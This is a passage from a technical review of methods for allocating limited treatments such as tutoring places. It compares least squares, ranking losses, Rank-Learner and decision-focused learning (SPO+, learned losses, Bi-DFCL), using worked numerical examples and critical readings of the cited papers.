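With a model that contained the right polynomial terms, least squares had lower regret than decision-focused learning. With a model that was linear in the five features, decision-focused learning did better, although its regret was still high. With a flexible model that could approximate many shapes, least squares did nearly as well as with the right polynomial, and again beat decision-focused learning. (The flexible decision-focused model took so long to fit that they switched to an approximate procedure above 500 observations,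 which may have held it back.)

An analyst worried about misspecification may therefore gain more from a flexible model than from a different training objective. But a flexible model does not help a district that has to use a formula parents can check by hand.

But flexible models need a lot of data. Bonvini, Kennedy and Keele (2023), in *Minimax optimal subgroup identification*, study how much this matters for decisions. In their set-up, the analyst chooses a threshold and treats everyone whose estimated effect is above it. For each person placed on the wrong side, the loss grows by the distance between their true effect and the threshold. If the estimation error near the threshold shrinks at rate r, this loss can shrink as fast as r^(1+α).

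For an effect function with smoothness 2, halving the error takes 8 times as many people with two characteristics and 128 times as many with ten. Halving the loss takes fewer than 3 times as many people with two characteristics and about 11 times as many with ten, if α = 1 and the outcomes and treatment probabilities are smooth enough not to slow the estimation down. Only accuracy near the threshold affects how fast the loss shrinks, so estimates elsewhere can improve extremely slowly without changing that rate.

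Bonvini and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, meaning that no method can achieve a faster rate on every problem that meets their assumptions. That includes decision-focused learning, although decision-focused learning could still do better on a particular problem or by a constant factor.

The assumptions are fairly demanding and include no unmeasured confounding, treatment probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1, and a product of α and the smoothness of the effect function that is no larger than the number of characteristics. The printed proof of the lower bound covers only the case where outcomes and treatment probabilities are relatively rough, though the paper states that a similar construction works in the smoother case. The estimator that attains the bound is more complicated than the DR-learner, which matches the bound only if its models of outcomes and treatment probabilities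 are accurate enough. Increasing α beyond 1 cannot help much, because an effect function that passes smoothly through the threshold must be close to it over some range of characteristics.

### How coarse the estimates can be

When a district has a budget, its cutoff depends on everyone's effects, so it has to estimate the cutoff too rather than choose it. Casacuberta and Hardt solve this problem and use the argument to derive a sample size. They divide the population into M groups, such as schools, and suppose that the budget covers K of them and that effects lie between 0 and 1. They aim for a (1 − ε)-optimal allocation, which achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible total effect, or 99% when ε = 0.01.

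Estimating one group's effect to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, so estimating all of them takes on the order of M/ε². Casacuberta and Hardt show that accuracy of about √ε is usually enough, which takes only on the order of M/ε. Their procedure estimates each group's effect to within some ρ, sorts the groups and treats the top K. The proof that this works has four steps:

1. If no estimate is off by more than ρ, the K-th largest estimate is within ρ of the true cutoff.
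2. The procedure therefore treats every group whose effect is more than 2ρ above the cutoff, and no group whose effect is more than 2ρ below it.
3. All the misplaced groups are within 2ρ of the cutoff, so replacing a deserving group with an undeserving one costs at most 4ρ.
4. If effects do not cluster too much, the share of groups this close to the cutoff is also proportional to ρ. The total loss is then proportional to ρ × ρ, so a loss of ε allows a ρ of about √ε.

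Suppose that the effects of tutoring range evenly from 0 to 10 points across many groups, and that the budget covers half of them. The best allocation then gains an average of 7.5 points per place. If every estimate is within 0.3 points of the truth, only groups with effects between 4.4 and 5.6 can be misplaced. Even if all the groups between 5 and 5.6 lost their places to those between 4.4 and 5, 12% of the places would lose an average of 0.6 points each, which is just under 1% of the best possible total gain.

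With a cruder argument, we would have to allow for a loss of 0.6 points on every place, or 8% of the best total. Guaranteeing 99% of the best total by that argument would require estimates 8 times as accurate, and therefore 64 times as many observations.

The requirement that effects not cluster too much is called ρ-regularity. Any range of effects at least 2ρ wide can contain at most a constant multiple of the number of groups it would contain if effects were evenly distributed. This is close to a margin condition with α = 1, except that it applies at every possible cutoff and ignores clustering on scales finer than 2ρ.

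Casacuberta and Hardt illustrate a violation with an example in which half the groups have an effect of 0.5 − 2ε and the other half 0.5 + 2ε. With ε = 0.01 and a ten-point scale, these are gains of 4.8 and 5.2 points. Estimates accurate to about √ε may not separate the two kinds of group, so the allocation may be no better than a lottery. But a lottery gains 5.0 points per place on average when the best possible is 5.2, so it achieves 96% of the best total. Adding 3% more places would raise this to 99%. Clusters somewhat further apart are worse, because coarse estimates can still confuse them and each mistake loses more points.

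The lottery's 96% also shows a weakness of this measure of success. If every group benefits by a similar amount, an allocation can come close to the best total without any useful targeting. In the example with effects from 0 to 10, a lottery achieves only 67%, so reaching 99% is much stronger evidence of useful targeting.

The formula M/ε also leaves out constants, which can be large. For 20 groups and ε = 0.01, it gives 2,000 observations. Guaranteeing that all 20 estimates are within 0.03 of the truth with 95% confidence, as in the tutoring example, takes about 74,000 by the formula in the proof. The case for the smaller number therefore rests on the tests with data from five randomised trials:

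| Trial | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Student Teacher Achievement Ratio, Tennessee | Small kindergarten class | Test score |
| Targeting the Ultra Poor, India | One-time capital grant | Household spending |
| National Supported Work | Job training | Earnings in 1978 |
| Acupuncture | Acupuncture for chronic headaches | Headache severity after a year |
| Postoperative pain | Liquorice gargle before intubation | Throat pain four hours after surgery |

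Casacuberta and Hardt divided each trial's participants into groups in several ways, tried every budget from one group to all groups, and repeated the sampling 50 times. On average, the allocation missed its target at fewer than 5% of the budgets. When it missed, the nearest budget that met the target was typically one group larger or smaller, and treating one extra group always made up the shortfall.

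These results support the claim that real effects rarely cluster in the harmful way, but they do not show how many participants a trial needs. Each simulated observation was a coin flip whose probability of heads equalled the group's effect, so averaging the flips estimated the effect directly. A real trial has to subtract the average outcome of untreated participants from the average outcome of treated participants, and both averages are noisy. It could therefore need many more participants than the simulations suggest, especially if effects are small compared with the ordinary variation in outcomes.

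The procedure still ranks groups by their predicted effects, and its success shows that the usual standard of accuracy is stricter than allocation requires. A trial too small to measure each school's effect precisely may still be large enough to choose the right schools, or schools that are nearly as good. The coarse estimates also show roughly how many groups are close to the cutoff, so a policymaker can often confirm that an allocation is near-optimal before paying for more data.

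### When better prediction is worth less than other improvements

The district may not need a prediction for each pupil. It could choose whole schools instead, which requires only one average per school. Casacuberta and Hardt report that 2024 work by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt shows that allocating to whole units can compete with targeting individuals if there is enough inequality between the units.

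Money spent on prediction could also pay for more places. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two by dividing the marginal benefit of treating more people by the marginal benefit of predicting better. If individual benefits follow a linear regression model with a normal distribution, this ratio is

√(share of variance explained) / (share of people treated).

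The numerator is the correlation between predicted and actual benefits. If the district's model explains 9% of the variation in pupils' gains, that correlation is 0.3. The ratio is then 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 with 200 places for 1,000 pupils, and 0.3/0.02 = 15 with 20 places.

The formula implies that a small percentage increase in the number of places is worth about as much as the same percentage increase in the correlation. Raising the correlation by a tenth, from 0.30 to 0.33, would be worth roughly 20 extra places in the district with 200, but only 2 in the district with 20. Better predictions usually require more information about each pupil, and collecting it through surveys or tests for 1,000 pupils could easily cost more than tutoring two more. When the benefit is a yes-or-no outcome, such as finding a job, the ratio is almost always higher, which favours adding places even more.

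The calculation requires a well-specified model, known costs and a figure for the variation explained. That figure is hard to obtain because nobody observes individual gains. Perdomo also limits the result to treatments that help a large share of people, and to budgets too small to reach all of them. If a treatment harms many of those who receive it, as an invasive medical examination might, better predictions also help identify the people who should not be treated.

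## Learning the order of effects instead of their size

Predict-then-rank estimates the size of every pupil's gain, but only the order of the estimates affects who gets a place. Some researchers therefore train models to predict the order directly. Their methods come from web search, where "learning to rank" means training a model to put the most relevant documents first.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

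Let sᵢ be the score that a model gives pupil i. A pointwise loss judges each score on its own. With the doubly robust score Γᵢ as the target, the usual choice is

pointwise loss = (1/n) Σ (Γᵢ − sᵢ)²,

so predict-then-rank is a pointwise method.

A pairwise loss looks at two pupils at a time. It converts the difference between their scores into a probability that pupil i should come first,

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

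and compares this with a label yᵢⱼ, which is 1 if pupil i has the larger effect and 0 if pupil j does:

pairwise loss = −Σ [yᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − yᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ)], summed over pairs.

Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the first pupil does have the larger effect and 2.13 if not. Scores of 103 and 101 give exactly the same losses. (Vanderschueren and colleagues print the last factor as 1 − log pᵢⱼ. This must be a slip, because the loss would then have no lower limit.)

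The pairwise loss weights all mistakes equally. The six pupils have gains of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and ranking Ben (8) above Ada (10) counts as much as ranking Fay (0) above Ada. A listwise loss multiplies each pair's term by a weight Δᵢⱼ, which is how much swapping the two pupils would change some measure of the whole ranking.

Vanderschueren and colleagues choose the area under the Qini curve as that measure. The pupil in position i gets a place at every budget from i to n, which is n − i + 1 budgets, so

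area = Σ (n − i + 1) × (effect of the pupil in position i).

Swapping two pupils therefore changes the area by the difference between their effects times the difference between their positions. In the best order, this is 2 × 1 = 2 for Ada and Ben, and 10 × 5 = 50 for Ada and Fay. The weights n − i + 1 follow from the assumption that every budget is equally likely. The paper relies on earlier work on LambdaMART, a ranking method from web search, for the claim that training with such weights maximises the area.

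### Labels for an order that nobody observes

The labels yᵢⱼ have to be estimated because nobody can judge directly which of two pupils would gain more from a tutor, whereas in web search people can judge which of two documents is more relevant. Errors in these estimates affect the ranking that a method learns from them.

*Treatment Targeting by AUUC Maximization with Generalization Guarantees* (2020) avoids estimated effects by writing the area under the uplift curve in terms of how a ranking orders observed outcomes within the treated and untreated groups. Suppose the treatment is tutoring and the outcome is passing a test. A good ranking should place tutored pupils who passed above tutored pupils who failed. Among untutored pupils, it should place those who failed above those who passed, since pupils who pass without help have little to gain. The area is a weighted combination of two ranking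 losses, one for each group.

*Uplift Modeling from Separate Labels* (Yamane, Yger and colleagues, 2018) shows that, apart from constants, the area under the uplift curve is a sum over all pairs of people, where each pair contributes the effect of the higher-ranked person minus the effect of the lower-ranked one. The area is largest when every pair is in the right order, so ranking people by their true effects maximises it.

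The simplest way to get labels is to compute a doubly robust score for each pupil and compare the scores. But noise that averages out under squared error may not average out in comparisons. Suppose pupils with one kind of record always have a score of 6, while pupils with another kind have a score of 20 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second kind gains more on average, 8 points against 6, so least squares would rank it higher. But the first kind has the higher score in 60% of comparisons between the two, so a pairwise loss would rank the first kind higher.

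Weighting each pair by its gap fixes this. The first kind's wins then count for 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and the second kind's for 0.4 × 14 = 5.6. Listwise weights include the gap, so a listwise loss should be less affected by noisy labels than a pairwise one.

### Experiments with ranking losses

Vanderschueren and colleagues tested all three losses on five datasets, using six methods for estimating effects. One dataset was synthetic. The others came from an online advertising trial by the company Criteo, a retailer's trial of two e-mail campaigns (split into two datasets) and a promotion at an online travel agency. Every method used gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

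The listwise loss gave the largest area in 16 of the 30 combinations, and the other two losses did so in 7 each. Listwise beat pointwise in 20, by the paper's count. Most of the differences are small compared with their standard errors, which are shown in brackets in this selection of results. A random order scores 0, and the travel agency's results are scaled so that the best combination scores 1.

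| Recipe and data | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-learner, synthetic | 0.183 (0.027) | 0.137 (0.016) | 0.242 (0.026) |
| DR-learner, synthetic | 0.055 (0.046) | 0.048 (0.047) | 0.056 (0.038) |
| DR-learner, travel promotion | 0.667 (0.111) | −0.481 (0.222) | −0.148 (0.222) |

The Z-learner divides a treated person's outcome by the probability of treatment, divides an untreated person's outcome by the probability of no treatment and flips its sign, then uses the result as a very noisy label. The listwise loss worked best with the Z-learner on all five datasets, which fits the argument about noisy comparisons. With the DR-learner, the pointwise loss was best on three of the five, and on the travel data the ranking losses did worse than a random order. The best combination of learner and loss used the listwise loss on three datasets and the pointwise loss on two.

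The paper also concludes that pointwise error is irrelevant for prioritising treatment, which goes too far. Its evidence is that the rankers often ranked well on the synthetic data despite very large squared errors. But a ranker's scores are not on the scale of the effects, so their squared error partly measures a difference in units. The six pointwise models are meant to predict effects, and among them the Z-learner had by far the smallest error (2.5, against 38 to 42 for the rest) and by far the best ranking (0.18, against about 0.05).

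*Learning to Rank for Optimal Treatment Allocation Under Resource Constraints* (Kamran, Makar and Wiens, 2024) makes a cleaner comparison, between two forests of decision trees that use the same doubly robust scores and differ only in their splitting rule. The baseline, a DR-learner, uses the standard rule, which splits people into groups so that the scores vary as little as possible within each group. The paper's own method, which later work calls the tree ranker, chooses the split that most increases the AUTOC of the whole sample, with each person ranked by the average score of their group.

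In two synthetic settings with 100 training examples, the tree ranker had the higher AUTOC in 24 and 23 of 30 runs. With 1,000 examples, it did so in 17 and 15 runs, about as often as expected by chance. Kamran and colleagues also rescaled the effects to represent chances of saving a life. With 250 examples and treatment for 30% of people, using the tree ranker saved 79.1% and 79.8% of the lives that a perfect ranking would save, compared with 75.2% and 74.6% for the baseline.

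The paper's theory is weaker support for ranking losses. One proposition states that for any model with some squared error, another model has a larger error and a better AUTOC. This is false for a model that overestimates every effect by one point, because it has some error but already ranks everyone correctly. The proposition does hold for models that rank someone wrongly, but only trivially, because multiplying the true effects by a large enough number gives a perfect ranking and a larger error. That does not show that training on squared error leads to a worse ranking.

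### Rank-Learner

Arno, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Learner*, address the problem of noisy labels. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit models of the outcomes and of the treatment probability, and compute an estimated effect τ̂(x) for each person by subtraction.
2. For each pair, compute a soft target, t = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τ̂(x) − τ̂(x′))/κ)). This is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 if the first person's estimated effect is much larger. The smoothness parameter κ sets what counts as "much": a small κ gives targets near 0 or 1, and a large κ gives targets near 0.5.
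3. Correct the target with the doubly robust scores Γ and Γ′: t̃ = t + [t(1 − t)/κ] × [(Γ − τ̂(x)) − (Γ′ − τ̂(x′))].
4. Train a scoring model g with the pairwise loss, using t̃ as the label.

Suppose the first-stage models predict gains of 7 points for Ivy and 5 for Jack, and κ is 2. The soft target is 0.73 in favour of Ivy. Ivy's doubly robust score is 3, which is 4 below her prediction, and Jack's is 7, which is 2 above his. The last bracket is −4 − 2 = −6, and the factor in front of it is 0.73 × 0.27 / 2, or about 0.1. The corrected label is therefore about 0.14, so these two pupils' results have changed it from mildly favouring Ivy to strongly favouring Jack.

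Putting the scores 3 and 7 straight into the formula for the soft target would give a similar label here, 0.12. But that formula is a curve, so noise in the scores would shift the average label. The correction follows the curve's slope at the estimated effects, which makes the label a straight-line function of the scores, and the noise averages out. Arno and colleagues tried the direct version too. With n = 100 its AUTOC was 0.34, while Rank-Learner reached 1.20 in the same test, though by n = 2,000 the two were almost equal. (The corrected labels sometimes fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and Rank-Learner then clips them, which weakens the averaging argument a little.)

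The correction also makes the loss Neyman-orthogonal, so small errors in the first-stage models have no first-order effect on the training of g. Halving those errors cuts the remaining distortion to about a quarter. Arno and colleagues tested this protection by forcing the first-stage models to be linear when the truth was not. With n = 250, the AUTOC of an uncorrected ranker, which trains on the soft targets from step 2, fell from 0.95 to 0.66. Rank-Learner's fell only from 1.28 to 1.19, and the DR-learner's only from 1.16 to 1.09. The DR-learner is also orthogonal but has no ranking loss, so the protection does not depend on using one.

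The next table gives the main results on synthetic data, averaged over five runs. The T-learner estimates effects by subtracting one outcome model's predictions from another's. The best possible AUTOC is 1.40. There are two samples, one for each stage, and n is the number of people in each.

| Method | n = 100 | n = 250 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
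| DR-learner | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Uncorrected ranker | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| Rank-Learner | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.37 |

Rank-Learner has the highest average at every sample size, but its lead nearly disappears by n = 2,000. At n = 100, the lead is smaller than the variation between runs, with standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.19 for Rank-Learner and the two effect estimators. The lead also looks smaller when measured by the average outcome from treating the top-ranked people, which at n = 100 was 0.47 with Rank-Learner, 0.46 with the T-learner and 0.59 with a perfect ranking.

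The uncorrected ranker never beats the T-learner, because its labels come from the same kind of subtraction and at best it can reproduce the order of those estimates. Switching to a ranking loss therefore brought no benefit by itself. Rank-Learner's lead over the DR-learner, which also uses doubly robust scores, suggests that a ranking loss and these scores work well together.

Part of that lead may come from tuning, though. Arno and colleagues tuned both rankers' settings, such as network width and learning rate, using a validation-data estimate of AUTOC, the measure later used to evaluate them. They tuned the effect estimators using those methods' own validation losses. Tuning alone cannot explain the lead, because the uncorrected ranker had the same advantage and gained nothing from it. A fairer test would have tuned the DR-learner on AUTOC as well.

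In a further comparison with more elaborate neural networks, the effect estimator FlexTENet scored 1.189 at n = 100 and Rank-Learner scored 1.195. At n = 2,000 both scored 1.358. Using the more elaborate network raised Rank-Learner's score at n = 100 from 1.00 to about 1.20, a larger difference than Rank-Learner's lead over the T-learner in the main test.

Arno and colleagues also used the Criteo advertising data, where the outcome is a visit to the advertiser's website. They removed some users from the training data so that treatment depended on users' characteristics, and kept the test data randomised. On a million test users, Rank-Learner's area under the uplift curve was 5.90 (in thousandths), against 5.17 for the DR-learner, 5.08 for the T-learner and 5.04 for the uncorrected ranker. Its standard deviation over five runs was 0.40, while the others' were between 1.1 and 1.7. These results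 are encouraging because they come from real outcomes, but the scores varied too much over only five runs to rank the methods reliably.

### Whether ranking is the easier task

Kamran et al. and Arno et al. both argue that ranking effects is easier than estimating their sizes, because the one function that gives the right sizes is among many that give the right order.

That is true of the order itself, but Rank-Learner's loss asks for more. For a given pair, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the soft target, which requires

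g(x) − g(x′) = (τ(x) − τ(x′)) / κ.

This holds for all pairs only if

g(x) = τ(x)/κ + c

for some constant c. So with unlimited data, a flexible enough model and any fixed κ, Rank-Learner recovers all the relative sizes. If Ada's gain exceeds Ben's by twice as much as Ben's exceeds Cal's, the scores show it. Multiplying them by κ and shifting them to match the average effect, which is a single number and fairly easy to estimate, would give every τ(x). In this sense Rank-Learner is an effect estimator with an unusual loss.

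As κ shrinks towards zero, the loss approaches one that depends only on the order of the effects. But the best scores then grow without limit. The correction also becomes very large for pairs with similar effects, which makes the labels noisier. Arno and colleagues considered values of κ from 0.25 to 3. The effects in their synthetic data have a standard deviation of roughly 1.5, so most of those values are far from pure ranking.

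The claim holds in a weaker form. Near the optimum, the loss penalises an error in the predicted gap between two people's effects in proportion to t(1 − t), which is 0.25 when the effects are equal and about 0.007 when they differ by 5κ. Training therefore puts little weight on getting large gaps exactly right and more on pairs whose order is in doubt. This seems to help slightly. At n = 2,000, Rank-Learner's AUTOC fell from 1.37 with κ = 0.5 to 1.36 with κ = 1.5 and 1.34 with κ = 3.

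Ignoring large gaps can also discard useful information. As Hu, Kallus and Mao explained in their study of decision-focused learning, observations far from any close decision still help to fit a model that has the right shape. Whether ranking is easier in practice therefore depends on how well the model fits and how noisy the labels are. The experiments suggest that ranking has a modest advantage in small samples, at least when the labels include a correction, and almost none in large ones.

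### One order for every budget

When a treatment costs the same for everyone, treating people in order of their true effects, largest first, is best at every budget. Averaging over budgets is therefore harmless if the model can produce that order. A straight line cannot produce it for the five groups with effects of 4, 4, 2, −3 and 7.

The falling order has the larger area, 43 against 41. Yamane and colleagues' identity explains the difference. The pairs that the falling order ranks correctly have gaps totalling 23 points, and the pairs it ranks incorrectly have gaps totalling 21. But a district that had places for only one group and chose its model by area would gain 4 points per pupil instead of 7.

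A different average can reverse the choice. The AUTOC, which gives extra weight to the first people treated, is 0.46 for the rising order and 0.38 for the falling one. Yadlowsky and colleagues' family of measures also includes one that puts all the weight on a single budget, which is the right measure for a district that knows how many places it has.

Training losses differ in the same way. The next table shows which line minimizes each loss for the five groups when the labels come from the exact effects.

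| Loss | Best straight line |
|---|---|
| Squared error | Falling |
| Pairwise | Rising |
| Listwise, weighted by area | Falling |
| Rank-Learner, κ = 1 point | Rising |
| Rank-Learner, κ = 5 points | Falling |

A pairwise loss does not always choose the line that puts the most pairs in the right order. Here it chooses a rising line, which orders four pairs of groups correctly, although a falling line would order five correctly (the first two groups are tied). This happens because the loss also depends on how far apart the groups are along the line. The four pairs are 10 steps apart in total and the five pairs only 9, which is enough to tilt the line upwards. The change with κ also shows that the choice of κ matters when the model is misspecified.

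None of these losses uses the district's budget. A listwise loss can use it if Δᵢⱼ is the change in total benefit from K places when pupils i and j swap ranks. Each pair's weight is then the gap between the two pupils' effects if they are on opposite sides of the cutoff, and zero otherwise. With 200 places for 1,000 pupils, about a third of all pairs would count towards the loss.

Even this can fail, for example when there is one place for the five groups and training starts from a falling line, which ranks group 1 first. Only pairs that include group 1 then have any weight. The pairs with groups 3 and 4 favour a falling line because those groups gain less than group 1. Together they outweigh the pair with group 5, which gains more than group 1. Training therefore stays with the falling line and never reaches the rising one, which would gain 7.

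Kamran and colleagues' results show a milder mismatch. With 1,000 training examples, the tree ranker and the baseline had similar AUTOCs, but the tree ranker did better when many people could be treated and slightly worse when few could. A hospital with beds for 10% of patients would therefore have done slightly better with the baseline.

Arno and colleagues defend ranking because it lets a single model serve every budget without retraining. This is useful if the budget changes often or is unknown when training begins. They add that knowing the order of effects is not enough when the decision depends on a threshold, such as treating everyone who gains more than the treatment costs.

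*Precedence-Aware Resource Allocation* (2026) points out that when treatment has several levels, there may be no single order that works for every budget, even if the effects are known perfectly. Suppose Kim would gain 2 points from one hour of tutoring a week and 10 from two hours, while Leo would gain 5 from one hour and 6 from two. If the district can pay for only one hour, Leo should have it, but if it can pay for two, Kim should have both, because that gains 10 points and an hour each would gain only 7.

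## Training on the allocation decision itself

Even a ranking loss that uses the budget can lead to the wrong allocation. Decision-focused learning uses the quality of the allocation as the training objective.

### The decision loss

The theory covers any decision with a linear objective. A decision-maker chooses w from a set S of permitted decisions and pays c·w, where c is a list of unknown costs and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. Let w*(c) be the cheapest decision when the costs are c. Someone who relies on a prediction ĉ will choose w*(ĉ), and the decision loss is

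ℓ(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, call it the SPO loss, after their title.

Filling K tutoring places is an example of this. Let wᵢ be 1 if pupil i gets a place and 0 otherwise, let the entries of w add up to K, and set each cost to minus the pupil's effect, cᵢ = −τᵢ. The decision with the lowest total cost is then the one with the largest total gain. The first term of the loss is minus the true gain of the K pupils with the largest predictions, and the second term subtracts the lowest possible cost, which is minus the largest possible gain. The loss is therefore the largest possible gain minus the gain achieved, which is the allocation regret. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2024), whose survey is also called *Decision-Focused Learning*, note that top-K selection remains a linear problem even if fractions of a place are allowed,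 because some best solution always uses whole places.

Regret is hard to minimise by gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly nudging each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. With the five groups whose effects are 4, 4, 2, −3 and 7, and places for only one group, every falling line has a regret of 3 points per pupil and every rising line has none. Regret as a function of the slope is therefore flat except for a drop at zero. If training starts at a slope of −0.1, a small nudge doesn't change the regret, so the gradient is zero and training stops.

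The same thing happens in any linear problem with a finite number of decisions to choose from. Liu adds that the expected loss is also flat for almost every prediction when the costs are uncertain. With one characteristic, the district could try both rankings. With thirty, there are far too many rankings to try, and Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that minimizing the SPO loss is at least as hard as minimizing the number of errors in a yes-or-no classification, which can itself be intractable.

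### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace the SPO loss with a surrogate, which they build in three steps:

1. Consider every permitted decision, not just the one that looks cheapest, but charge each one α times the amount by which its predicted cost exceeds the minimum. The highest true cost minus this charge is at least as large as the true cost of the decision that looks cheapest.
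2. Fix α at 2.
3. In the charge, replace the minimum predicted cost with the predicted cost of the truly best decision, which cannot be lower.

The result is

ℓ_SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c).

This loss is never smaller than the SPO loss, and it is convex in the prediction, so gradient descent on the predictions cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

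For K places, the formula becomes easier to read. Give each pupil an adjusted score vᵢ = 2τ̂ᵢ − τᵢ. Then

SPO+ = (sum of the K largest v) − (sum of v over the K pupils with the largest true effects).

It is zero only if no undeserving pupil has a larger v than a deserving one. For a deserving pupil i and an undeserving pupil j, this means

τ̂ᵢ − τ̂ⱼ ≥ (τᵢ − τⱼ)/2.

Regret only requires the deserving pupil to come first. SPO+ also requires the predicted gap to be at least half the true gap.

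Suppose there are three places for the six pupils with gains of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and a model predicts 9 for Ada, 5 for Ben, 7 for Cal, 6 for Dee, 3 for Eli and 1 for Fay. Dee gets a place instead of Ben, so the regret is 8 − 4 = 4. The adjusted scores, twice the prediction minus the true gain, are 8, 2, 8, 8, 4 and 2. The three highest sum to 24, and those of the three pupils with the largest true gains sum to 18, so the SPO+ loss is 6. Training on this loss raises Ben's prediction and lowers Dee's by the same amount. The two predictions meet at 5.5, and just past that point the regret is zero, but training continues until the loss is also zero, with Ben's prediction at 6.5 and Dee's at 4.5.

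Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, given full knowledge of the distribution, minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the regret if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. Symmetry matters because the gradient compares the best decision for the actual costs c with the best decision for 2ĉ − c, their mirror image around the prediction. If the prediction is the mean and the distribution is symmetric, c and its mirror image are equally likely, so their contributions to the gradient cancel out. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) adds bounds on how much regret can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum.

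Without symmetry, SPO+ can fail even for a fully flexible model. The pairwise ranking loss failed when "steady" pupils always scored 6, while "variable" pupils scored 20 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of each competes for a place, and d is the steady pupil's predicted lead. The expected SPO+ loss is

0.6 × max(0, 6 − 2d) + 0.4 × max(0, 14 + 2d),

which is lowest at d = 3. The place goes to the steady pupil, although the variable pupil gains more on average. Least squares would get this right.

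The theorem also places no restriction on the model, and in that case least squares finds the best decision too. The reason for using SPO+ is to do better with a restricted model, which the theorem does not cover. For the five groups, it works well. With places for one group, the SPO+ loss is lowest for lines with a slope of 5 or more, so training moves away from the falling line and gains 7 points per pupil instead of 4. It also finds the better ranking when there are places for three or four groups. (With places for two, groups 1 and 2 tie for the second place, and the result depends on how the formula breaks the tie.)

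But if group 3's effect rises from 2 to 8, minimizing the SPO+ loss no longer picks the best line. There are places for only one group, and no sloping line can rank group 3 first, so the best available choice is a rising line, which gives the places to group 5 and gains 7. The SPO+ loss is lowest at a slope of about −1.2, which gains 4. The loss heavily penalizes a rising line for ranking group 4, which tutoring harms, above group 3, even though that ranking doesn't affect who gets the places.

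In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path experiments, the advantage of SPO+ generally grew as the model became more misspecified, a case the theorem doesn't cover. A linear model trained with SPO+ even beat a random forest, a much more flexible method, when the true relationship was highly nonlinear. Hu, Kallus and Mao found the opposite in their route-finding test, so the result probably depends on which flexible method is used and how much data there is.

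### Perturbed decisions and learned losses

Adding random noise to the predictions also produces a useful gradient. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, describe a method by Berthet and colleagues that adds noise many times, finds the best decision each time and averages the results. If only Ben and Dee are competing for the last place, with predictions of 5 and 6 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each, Ben gets the place in about 24% of draws and the average regret is about 3.0. Raising his prediction to 5.5 increases his share to 36% and lowers the average regret to about 2.6, so the gradient is no longer zero. The method has to solve the allocation problem many times at every training step, which takes little computation when it only means sorting pupils but a lot for something like a delivery schedule.

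Shah and colleagues prefer to learn a loss before training begins. For each training case, they sample predictions near the true values, compute the decision loss of each one, and fit a simple convex function to the results. The simplest version is a weighted squared error,

Σ wₗ (ŷₗ − yₗ)²,

where an item close to being chosen or dropped gets a large weight, and an item far from the cutoff gets a small one. Another version has separate weights for overestimates and underestimates. Training then uses the fitted function and never has to solve the allocation problem again. In three resource allocation tasks, the learned losses led to better decisions than ordinary training every time, and beat surrogates designed by hand in two.

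This method assumes that predictions will be close to the true values, because the fitted function is accurate only near those values, but predicted treatment effects are often far from the truth. A pupil 5 points above the cutoff might get almost no weight because small errors don't matter for that pupil, even though the model's errors may be 10 points.

### When nobody observes the effects

All these methods also require training data that contain c. A delivery company eventually learns how long each road took to drive. A school district never learns how much the treatment changed an individual pupil's outcome, so it cannot compute the best allocation, w*(c), which SPO+ needs for every training case.

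Errors in the doubly robust scores are less of a problem for regret itself than for SPO+. The gain from the best allocation is unknown but the same for every model, so minimizing regret means maximizing the total gain of the pupils chosen. The sum of their scores estimates this total, and the errors average out. They do not average out in SPO+, because its formula changes slope at zero. If the outcome is passing or failing a test, the scores may cluster around a few widely separated values and be far from symmetric, like those of the variable pupils.

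Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Decision-Focused Causal Learning for Large-Scale Marketing Optimization*, estimate decision quality from a randomised trial. They developed their method, Bi-DFCL, for Meituan, a Chinese food delivery platform that must choose a discount level for each recipient within a budget. Their estimate of the average outcome is

(1/N) Σ (N / N_tᵢ) × zᵢ × rᵢ,

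where rᵢ is the outcome, N_tᵢ is the number of people who received the same treatment as person i, and zᵢ is 1 if the model would have chosen that treatment for person i and 0 otherwise. If the trial gave each of five discounts to a fifth of the recipients, about one recipient in five got the discount that the model would choose, and each of these counts five times. The estimate is right on average but noisy, because it discards the other four fifths of the outcomes. To obtain a gradient, Zhang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no zᵢ with a probability that changes smoothly with the predictions, or estimate the gradient by perturbing the decisions.

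Trials are expensive, while ordinary sales records are plentiful but confounded. In one of Meituan's datasets, the models trained on 2.0 million trial records and 33.8 million observational ones. Bi-DFCL combines them using three networks:

1. A teacher network learns from the trial to predict outcomes under every discount. It then stays fixed.
2. A target network, the one that will make the decisions, learns from the observational data by least squares. For discounts that a recipient did not get, its training label is a mixture of the teacher's prediction and its own.
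3. A bridge network sets the proportions of the mixture for each recipient and discount. If the teacher's share is zero, the target network's own prediction is its label, so nothing pulls it away. If the share is one, it has to match the teacher.

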